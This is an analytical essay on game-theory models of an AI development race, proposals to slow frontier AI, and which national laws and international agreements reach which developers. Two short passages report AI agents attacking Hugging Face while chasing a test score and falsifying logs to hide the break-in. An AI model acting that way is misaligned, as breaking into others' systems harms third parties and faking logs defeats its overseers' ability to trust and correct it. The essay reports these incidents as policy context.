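*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a simple race between n teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and m and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

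Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures how much it minds losing. At e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, not even its own. All the teams then choose the same s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/m. Winning, rather than losing to an equally safe rival, is worth se, so the expected gain is εse/m. The cost is that the team's own AI becomes riskier by ε, which matters only in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. Gain and cost balance when

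se/m = 1/n, so s = m/(ne)

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety (s = 1). With m = 1 and e = 0.5, two teams choose s = 1, while four choose s = 0.5, which means a 50% chance of disaster. Extra rivals reduce each team's chance of winning, so each team gives less weight to the danger of its own AI. They don't increase the gain from cutting corners.

### When the teams know who is ahead

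Now suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability. The leader is ahead of the second team by Δ and chooses a safety level s. To overtake it, the second team has to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ. Its AI would then work with a probability of about s − Δ, so that is what overtaking is worth. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The second team therefore holds back if

s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e

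The leader can maintain a safety level of Δ/e, where Δ is its lead, or complete safety if its lead is at least e. With e = 0.5, a lead of 0.4 allows a safety level of 0.8, but in a close race, a lead of 0.05 allows only 0.1.

The table gives the chance of disaster from the paper's formulas, again with m = 1 and e = 0.5.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Four teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 50% |
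| Everybody's capability | 42% | 61% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 68% |

In Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, the danger rises when teams know about their own or each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak takes risks to catch up, and a leader that sees a rival close behind takes risks to stay ahead. The race is always safest when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. Whether it is safer for teams to know only their own capability or everyone's depends on how much capability matters relative to risk-taking, and on the level of enmity between teams.

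### Later models

A close race can be safer than one with a clear leader. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that can either deploy a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. If the state that is behind is very weak, or doesn't much mind losing, it waits, and the gap makes both states safer. But a state that is only somewhat behind and dreads losing may gamble on an unsafe version, because it has little chance of winning otherwise. In that case, the danger falls if the lagging state catches up.

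In the same model, safety research can increase the overall chance of disaster. In one example, both states always deploy the most powerful version they have when each attempt carries less than about a 17% risk of disaster. Above about 20%, they can settle on being much more careful. A technical advance that cut the risk per attempt from just above 20% to just below 17% would therefore make a disaster more likely overall.

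In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked when two selfish firms would slow down without a government telling them to. In their model, firms can change speed at any time, while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. Whenever the more capable firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. If the danger is low, both race forever. If it is high, a firm in the lead eventually stops until safety knowledge or its rival catches up. At intermediate levels of danger, either outcome is possible. Firms can therefore restrain themselves, but only if they think the danger is large enough to threaten their own profits.

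Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimated the benefit of slowing down together. Three companies start with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and work towards AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If they race, they take 18 months and face a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they all accept the research limit that is best for them as a group, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 4.1%. Requiring every company to spend a quarter of its compute on safety, without limiting speed, reduces the chance from 75% to only 53.6%.

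The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the strength of competition to make the companies race at that speed. The results are therefore not forecasts. With a starting risk below about 12%, no strength of competition reproduces the assumed race. The comparison still gives a reason to think that time matters more than the size of the safety budget. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly argues that if companies develop AI twice as fast, they have half as long to use each generation for safety research before the next one replaces it.

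### How well these models fit the market

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the first powerful AI decides the contest. So far, companies have done well without leading. OpenAI and Google have large AI businesses although Anthropic has the top score, and Chinese developers win customers who want something cheaper. If a company can keep its customers after losing the lead, it minds losing less, which lowers e and makes the race safer. Rapid self-improvement could change this, because a small lead might quickly become permanent. Anyone who expects that has more reason to fear both the race and falling behind, as Amodei does.

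The assumption that positions are either known or unknown is also too simple, because anyone can look up the scores of released models but the strongest American models are internal. Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain, which seems to contradict the result that ignorance is safest. The results differ because the teams in the 2013 model choose once and can't react. Fudenberg and Koh's firms keep choosing, so each is more willing to hold back if it would soon notice the other racing ahead. Repeated choice is closer to a market in which companies release new models every few weeks.

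Safety work slows a company down when it uses compute or delays a release. But some of it also helps sell products, since customers don't want an agent that attacks strangers or ignores instructions. In November, Amodei (2026) described a similar effect on hiring in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top". It probably works best for practices that customers and recruits can see, and outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has reduced the chance of a rare catastrophe.

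The formula Δ/e also depends on which team counts as second. Anthropic's nearest rivals are OpenAI and Google, which were only three points behind it on the Artificial Analysis index in early December. The lead of roughly four to eight months over China belongs to the American companies as a group, so they can use it to slow down only if they all do so at about the same time.

### Amodei's proposals

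In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down now. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. And in July, agents running on OpenAI models had attacked Hugging Face while trying to do well on a test. He thought a more capable group of agents with similar faults could, within 6 to 12 months, take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

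Amodei had seen little point in the pause that others proposed in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. Today's models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study these problems directly. He believes an extra year or two for this work could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with the same access as an employee, that companies in democracies agree on limits, and that their governments then seek an arrangement with China.

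The November essay outlines American legislation based on this, including a speed limit on self-improvement. A company would have to wait before using a new frontier model to make future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports a recommended wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself and may lengthen it.

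### What a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay

A wait of 60 to 90 days would use up between a quarter and three-quarters of a lead of four to eight months. Kimi K3.1 Pro reportedly matched an American model in 93 days. If the lead were that short, a 90-day wait would use up almost all of it.

The comparison is misleading, because the American company would not stand still during the wait. It could go on training models with the help of its staff and its older models. METR's assessment of Anthropic, which it published in November, allows a rough upper limit on the cost. It found that Anthropic was progressing 1.9 times as fast as before and attributed about 80% of the increase to AI. Without any help from AI, the speed would be about 1.18, so in 90 days the company would make

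90 × 1.18 / 1.9 ≈ 56 days

of progress at its present speed, and lose 34 days. A 60-day wait would cost 23 days. Since the company could keep using its older models, the real cost should be lower, though the 80% figure is very uncertain.

Even a loss of 34 days is only between a seventh and a little over a quarter of the American lead. But the loss would recur with every new model covered by the rule. Two such waits a year would set American developers back by up to 68 days, and at that rate a seven-month lead would last about three years if Chinese developers kept up their own pace. Each wait would also lose more time if AI did more of the research. If a new model made research five times as fast as its predecessor did, waiting 90 days to use it would lose 72 days of progress. The loss is small while self-improvement is modest, but it grows as self-improvement speeds up, which is also when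 waiting would be most useful.

The 93-day figure is weaker evidence about the lead than it seems, because a model can match one American model without matching the best one. Kimi K3.1 Pro was twelfth on the Artificial Analysis index by early December.

The wait delays only the use of a new model to build its successors. The company could still sell the model at once, criminals could still try to misuse it, and Chinese developers could still train on its answers. Computing power would also keep growing. In Gan's calculations, a company that halves the share of its compute devoted to research takes only 22.1 months instead of 18, because it has more chips by the time it reaches each later stage.

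A few waits would fall far short of the extra year or two that Amodei wants. Even if each wait stopped all progress, it would take four to six of them to gain one year. A company might also avoid the rule by releasing many small improvements, unless the law compared each new model with the last one that had completed its wait. The main benefit is probably the more modest one of giving staff time to examine a new model before it influences the next one, when a hidden fault would be easier to contain.

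### Whether a company can slow down alone

David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of advisers on science and technology, told Anthropic and OpenAI in September to "go ahead" and slow down. According to Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), he argued that the two companies have a duopoly at the frontier, so they need neither a new regulator nor an exemption from competition law to slow down. He added that they would be liable for the damage if their products enabled a serious cyberattack, so they already have a selfish reason to make those products less powerful but more reliable. If they refused to slow down without the rules they wanted, he wrote, people would know that they were trying to use regulation against competitors.

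Anthropic has since done some of what he suggested. It postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and says it will wait longer if its safety work isn't ready. The Straits Times reports that the delay let the company move staff to security and fix more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems. The delay suggests that a leading company can slow down without permission, at least for a few weeks.

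But a short delay by one company is much easier than a long one. In Gan's model, when one company slows down, its rivals slow only partly, so the risk falls much less than under a common limit. The index scores also cast doubt on the term "duopoly", since Google is level with OpenAI. If Anthropic and OpenAI slowed down for a year, Google could overtake both. If all three agreed to slow down, they would be competitors jointly restricting what they sell, which is the kind of agreement that competition law exists to prevent. Sacks's advice is reasonable for delays of weeks, but it doesn't address the case for coordinating longer ones.

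*Pacing the Frontier*, a statement signed in July 2026 by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, says that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down by itself. It asks the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI research, so that the world would have the option of slowing down. It does not ask for a slowdown itself.

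The people who signed that wording disagree about a good deal. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* lists Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signers. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he prefers a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the American company Thinking Machines, wants companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government gets involved. The number of signatures is therefore good evidence that many insiders want the option to slow down, but weak evidence that they would want to use it now.

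Others doubt the warnings themselves. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, regards talk of human extinction as self-serving. Such talk can help a leading company by making its product sound powerful, and it may lead to rules that smaller rivals can't afford. Anthropic was also preparing to go public when Amodei wrote his first essay. Mensch has an interest too, since Mistral would have to pay to comply with any new rules that applied to it. Postponing a model costs Anthropic money, so its 14-day delay is better evidence of its sincerity than the essays are, although the delay is far shorter than the wait Amodei recommends for everyone. Neither side's motives show how large the danger is, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model the size of the danger determines whether restraint makes sense.

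Some critics think Amodei asks for too little. He rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi wants Amodei to say whether he would still oppose a pause if every country joined it. His answer would distinguish his worry about China from his belief that companies can build the technology safely.

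### Whether Chinese competition rules out slowing

In June, Sacks had used the usual argument against strict regulation to oppose a system of government approval like the one for medicines. Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* quotes him as saying that the United States was only six to nine months ahead, so "every month counts". His September post shows that he accepts voluntary slowing, which is consistent with his earlier argument only if a voluntary slowdown is less dangerous than a compulsory one. That could be true, because a company can speed up again as soon as a rival comes close, while a regulator might take months to change a rule. However, a voluntary slowdown also shortens the lead.

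The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied to Sacks in July with *An open letter to David Sacks*. He agreed that China was closing the gap but denied that American regulation was the reason, and suggested that the United States consider working with China instead. He is probably right about regulation. American companies faced few binding rules on frontier models at the time, and differences in compute and what Chinese developers learn from American models explain much more of the gap.

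If Chinese progress partly follows American progress, a US slowdown would also slow China, which weakens the argument that slowing down hands China the lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China six to seven months behind and estimates that it would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow American work. Distillation is only one way followers benefit, since they can also wait for training data and practice tasks to become cheaper.

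The newsletter then considers two kinds of slowdown. If American companies accepted limits on compute or automated research, they would lose much of their lead but probably not all of it, because each further step in capability takes several times more compute and China is short of chips. If they instead kept finished models private for longer, China might gain nothing, because six more months of secrecy would deprive Chinese developers of about six months of new models to learn from. On this reasoning, the United States could regulate its own companies without first reaching agreement with China.

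The estimate of 13 to 14 months rests on thin evidence. It draws on past relations between compute and capability, a few distillation experiments and the author's judgement. It also describes how far behind Chinese developers would be without American models, not how fast they would progress if those models improved more slowly. Still, it seems right that slower American progress would slow Chinese developers too, so subtracting the length of an American delay from the American lead overstates how much of the lead would be lost.

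Amodei's wait belongs with the first kind of slowdown, since it restricts research but not sales. Adding a release delay would protect the lead better, but the public would know even less about the most capable models. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, hidden capabilities make restraint hard to sustain. Evaluators inside the companies could reduce that problem among American companies, but they would not reassure Chinese companies unless China trusted their reports.

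The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei insists a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies. He wants to keep restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment and better protect American models against theft and unauthorised distillation. These measures would preserve the lead time that the companies would then use for safety work.

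In China, the same combination looks like a US attempt to stay ahead. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the state-run *Global Times*, which called the proposal an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". The complaint has some force, because Amodei proposes that both countries slow down while the US restricts China's supply of chips, and a Chinese official could reasonably ask what China would gain. But a newspaper's editorial line doesn't show what Chinese developers would accept. DeepSeek's December policy on withholding weights suggests that at least one of them has similar concerns about some of the dangers.

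Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's results suggest a further problem with relying on a larger lead. A state that dreads losing is most likely to gamble when it is behind but still capable, as China is. Chip controls would make the race safer if China fell too far behind to compete or did not see second place as a disaster. Otherwise, they could encourage the recklessness that the lead was meant to prevent. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe model states deploying military technology, so their results apply less well to companies selling coding assistants.

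The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes Anthropic acknowledging that a meaningful slowdown would need several well-funded developers in several countries to agree. The United States and China have taken one small step, a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. The hotline lets one government warn the other after something has gone wrong, but it doesn't let either check whether the other's companies have slowed down. In early October, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

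## Which laws and agreements reach which developers

In December 2026, an agreement between three American companies would cover the frontier. An agreement covering every model as good as the best one a year earlier would need at least ten developers in three countries, and those developers could not take back the weights that several of them have already published. Current law reaches less far than that wider agreement would: the new American state laws on frontier AI probably bind no Chinese, European or Emirati developer, and China's domestic rules mostly concern services offered inside China.

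### How a rule can reach a developer

A government has the most power over developers based in its territory, because it can inspect them, fine them or order them to stop. Moving abroad does not always end that power. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) recounts the case of Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore. In December 2025, Meta signed a deal to buy Manus, but a Chinese security review led the companies to reverse the deal.

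A country can also make its rules a condition of access to its market, as the EU does with the AI Act. This works on companies that want customers there, but a developer that earns nothing from that market has little to lose. Many laws also exempt smaller developers based on compute or revenue. A country that controls the supply of chips can limit what foreign developers can train, and any country can regulate companies that host models on its territory.

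Once a developer publishes its weights, most of these powers weaken. The home government can still punish the developer and block its next release, but it can't retrieve the copies. A foreign regulator can forbid companies in its market to use the model, though anyone can still download it from a server elsewhere. The developer may also fall below revenue thresholds, because a company that gives its model away can have millions of users and a small income. Chip controls act before training, so publication doesn't undo them, but they do little to stop people running a finished model on chips they already own.

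Companies that host models are the best remaining point of control, because most users of a model as large as Kimi K3.1 Pro rent it from a company that a government can find and regulate. A well-funded criminal group could still run a private copy, and small models don't need a host. California and New York define a developer as someone who has trained a model, so they place no duties on companies that only host one. The chairmen of two House committees want to restrict buyers instead, by banning Chinese models from federal systems.

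### The American state laws

California's *SB 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Most of its duties apply to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million of revenue in the previous calendar year. These larger developers must publish and follow a safety framework, summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally. The law addresses catastrophes, which it defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident.

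New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use the same two thresholds. The table draws on the American law firm Davis Polk (2026) for New York and on Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) for Illinois.

| Law | Start | Maximum fine | Distinctive duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | $1 million per violation | Incident reports within 15 days; protection for whistleblowers |
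| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Incident reports within 72 hours; a filing with the state regulator, renewed every two years |
| Illinois SB 315 | 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | A yearly independent audit from 2028 |

As written, these laws can apply to foreign developers. California's definitions set no location requirement, and New York's law covers developers that develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. Publishing weights also counts as deployment in California, because the definition includes making a model available for copying or modification. The laws don't cover Chinese developers for now because they use too little compute. ChinaTalk, citing Epoch AI, puts the largest Chinese training runs at roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a fifth of the threshold. Mistral Large 4 probably used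 about the same amount of compute.

The threshold may miss strong American models too. According to Anthropic's chief scientist, most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP. If that figure includes everything the law counts, SB 53 doesn't require a risk summary for most of them, although Anthropic publishes one anyway. The problem should get worse as training becomes more efficient. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a capability that takes 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP today will drop to the threshold in

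12 × ln 2 / ln 3 ≈ 7.6 months

California's legislators wrote in the state's frontier AI law that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks. They also required the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year.

The duty to report incidents is also narrow. In July nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face and falsified logs to hide it, according to a Reuters report cited in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Because nobody is known to have died and the damage was evidently far below $1 billion, California's definition would have required OpenAI to report the attack only if the agents had deceived the company itself to escape its controls, and had done so in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI could have disputed whether the attack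 met that test. The duty is even weaker for downloaded models, since it begins when the developer discovers an incident and the developer can't see private copies.

### China's rules for services at home

China's main AI rules apply to services more than to models. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, cover anyone who offers such a service to the public in mainland China, regardless of compute or revenue. They exempt organisations that develop a model without offering it to the Chinese public. Only services that could influence public opinion need a security assessment and algorithm registration.

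Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated content with both a notice that people can see or hear and hidden data in the file that identifies the provider. Older laws set the fines for violating the measures, and the data protection law sets the highest, at 50 million yuan (about $7 million) or 5% of turnover.

These duties don't pass to whoever downloads the weights. A German company that runs a Kimi model for German customers has no service in China to register, and someone with a private copy can leave out the labels.

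### Four developers compared

The table applies the laws to one American, one Chinese, one French and one Emirati developer. It assumes that OpenAI has trained at least one model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. McDonald Hopkins' *Big tech, meet big oversight* (2026) makes the same assumption when it lists OpenAI among the companies that the Illinois law is likely to affect.

| Law | OpenAI | Moonshot | Mistral | Technology Innovation Institute |
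|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois laws | Yes | Probably not, too little compute | Probably not, too little compute | No, far too little compute |
| EU AI Act, basic duties | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes for general models it offers in the EU; unclear for Falcon-Emirati |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk duties | Yes | Probably | Probably | No |
| China's registration and labelling rules | No, it offers no public service there | Yes | Only if it offers a public service there | Only if it offers a public service there |
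| China's temporary registration of AI exports | No | Yes for listed technologies; unclear for open release | No | No |
| American export controls | Yes, including on its models | Indirectly, through chips | Indirectly, through chips | Indirectly, through chips |

The US extended its chip controls on 16 November, when the Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Renting chips abroad had been one way Chinese developers made up for the ones they couldn't buy.

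### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's list of controlled exports. They would ban six from export and require a licence for the other 17, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal. The bans would cover tools that generate malicious code for attacking critical systems, and models trained on "core data", the state's most sensitive category.

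A developer would need a licence to export the weights, source code or other core technology of a large model that meets any one of three tests:

- at least 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute
- at least two trillion parameters
- a place in the world's top ten for performance, usage, safety, training efficiency or something similar.

No released Chinese model was thought to meet the compute test by 20 October, but ChinaTalk counts four that met the size test, including Kimi K3. Kimi K3.1 Pro and Qwen4-Max have since met it too. Chinese developers favour very large mixture-of-experts models, so the size test covers models that a compute test misses. The top-ten test is the vaguest, and could cover a fairly weak model just because many people use it.

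The draft exempts technology that is already public, but a new model's first release could still need clearance. For open-source development, the commerce ministry promises automatic licences that let an export proceed once the developer has registered it, according to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. The draft would therefore leave open release legal in most cases, while giving Beijing a chance to see the largest models first and a procedure it could tighten later.

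None of the proposed bans or licences is in force. The consultation closed on 15 November, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the changes as a proposal on 3 December. But a temporary duty to register exports of the listed technologies took effect on the day of the announcement. It covers licensing weights to foreign users, though Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) describes its scope as unsettled. Nineteen days after the duty began, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, so registration has evidently not stopped open release.

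Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, connect the draft with recent decisions by Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot to limit their models' ability to attack computer systems. The timing doesn't fit Moonshot very well, because it launched Kimi K3.1 Pro a week after the announcement. That is very little time to change a training set, unless the company knew about it in advance. The explanation is more plausible for Alibaba, which launched Qwen4-Max without releasing its weights a month after the draft appeared.

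#### Comparison with American control

In June the US government barred foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models, even through a website. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) reports that China's draft controls would restrict the transfer of the technology itself but not access through APIs, websites and apps. The two approaches differ because of how each country's companies release their models. The US government can cut off existing customers of a closed model, while China has to act before the weights are released.

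China's approach is more predictable in one respect, because companies can read and comment on the draft, a chance Anthropic didn't get in June. The United States briefly had a general rule of its own. In January 2025 the Biden administration introduced a licence requirement for exporting the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and the Trump administration withdrew it that May. That rule did not cover published weights either.

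### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026 the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Ten companies and four non-profit organisations signed with them. The companies were Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral, Cohere, Hugging Face, Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Sakana AI and Synthesia. This list comes from the Canadian prime minister's office, as reported in Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

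Britain, Japan and the American Treasury secretary attended the meeting, but Britain and Japan are not on the list. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* includes Japan among the first supporters, perhaps because Japan attended.

The developers promised to disclose their models' known risks, let qualified outsiders test them, and create ways to shut them down, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). The signatories also plan a public collection of test results in a standard format, which would make developers much easier to compare. Mistral can keep the shutdown promise only for models on its own servers.

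The Call is not binding. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had no objection to the text but that it would fail without regulators to follow it up. He is probably right about companies that want to cut corners, but the Call may still be useful to those willing to cooperate, because a common test format depends more on agreement than on fines.

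### The Manchester Compact and the US-China talks

Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants members to sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI at a summit that November. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four aims: human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and beneficial use.

The G20 fits the market better than the Paris group because it includes the United States, China, France and the EU. The United Arab Emirates is not a member, but this matters little while Falcon models stay small. Agreement would be difficult, though, because the G20 works by consensus and President Trump will still be in office at the time of the summit. He wrote in a September post that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", as quoted in Associated Press' *UK's Burnham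 warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

In September, the United States and China announced a separate dialogue on AI and a line for reporting incidents to each other. The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", but "super intelligence" is just Trump's preferred name for AI, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Before the two presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the dialogue to include exchanging methods for testing advanced models before release, Reuters' *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026) reports. After the meeting, he said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). That agreement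 does not limit what companies train or release.

Xi, Burnham and Bessent have all called for humans to stay in control of AI. The phrase is very easy to agree on, and none of them has proposed a way to check whether another country's developers are complying.

Even the incident line requires domestic law. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that the US and Chinese governments would first have to make their companies report serious incidents. He expects these to include an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country. California's law requires reports only for much worse events, and the United States had no equivalent federal standard when Davis Polk wrote about the state laws. Without one, the US government may have to rely on companies to report incidents voluntarily.

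### How many developers an agreement would need

Today's frontier developers are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which are close together on the Artificial Analysis index and well ahead of any Chinese developer. All three have their headquarters in the United States, so a single government could bind them by law. Two of the three have joined the Paris Call.

Three developers would be enough for an agreement on testing or disclosure. A limit on the speed of AI development is harder, because Meta and SpaceX have enough chips to reach the present frontier fairly soon. A limit that lasted longer than the American lead would also need China's participation, or at least some confidence that Chinese progress would slow too.

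Of the roughly ten developers that have caught up with the frontier of a year ago, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral have signed the Paris Call. GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, is a reasonable yardstick for that frontier. CAISI judged Z.ai's GLM-5.2 about equal to it, and Mistral Large 4 is slightly ahead of it on Frandroid's combined score. Models from Moonshot, DeepSeek and Xiaomi have outscored the Large 4 preview on the Artificial Analysis index. Alibaba, Meta and the three leaders bring the count to ten. The count is rough because it mixes three scales, and SpaceX, Microsoft and Tencent may also belong in it.

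Even an agreement among all ten developers could cover only future models. At least five of them have published weights at roughly this level, so an agreement about existing models would also have to bind hosts and users around the world. When an ability first appears in a closed American model, governments therefore have a limited period in which dealing with three companies is enough. AISI's figures suggest that this period lasts four to seven months in cybersecurity.

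### Whether having few developers makes governance easier

Having few developers clearly helps during that period. The American government easily found the right people to contact when it restricted Anthropic's and OpenAI's newest models in June, though the restrictions may have been unwise. It is also far more practical to place outside evaluators inside three companies than inside thirty.

The state laws give some support to the common argument that a few very rich companies can shape the rules in their favour. California's legislators cut their maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. Anthropic spends $1 million on compute and infrastructure in about 13 minutes at its third-quarter rate. New York's legislature originally set fines of $10 million and $30 million, then cut them to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison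 Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Andrews, writing for the privacy association IAPP, attributes the softening of the New York bill partly to pressure from the technology industry.

Concentration may not be the reason, though. Industries with hundreds of small companies also lobby successfully, usually through trade associations, and Mistral and Aleph Alpha helped weaken European proposals in 2023 despite their tiny market share. The leading companies also don't always want the same thing. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and Meta refused to sign a European code that its main rivals accepted. In Illinois, lawmakers changed the audit rules to address concerns from Anthropic and others, according to the local radio station Rewind 93.5, but kept the audits. The $500 million threshold also spares small competitors most of the cost, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the leading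 companies wrote these laws to keep others out.

Regulators' dependence on the companies for information seems a more serious problem than lobbying. Outsiders don't know how much compute the leading models used or what the unreleased ones can do, so regulators have to take much of this on trust. The American government's testing centre has a budget of about $10 million a year, an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to the Associated Press. Anthropic spends that much on compute in a little over two hours. Regulators have less to do with only three companies to watch, but they still need enough staff and computing power to check what the companies report.
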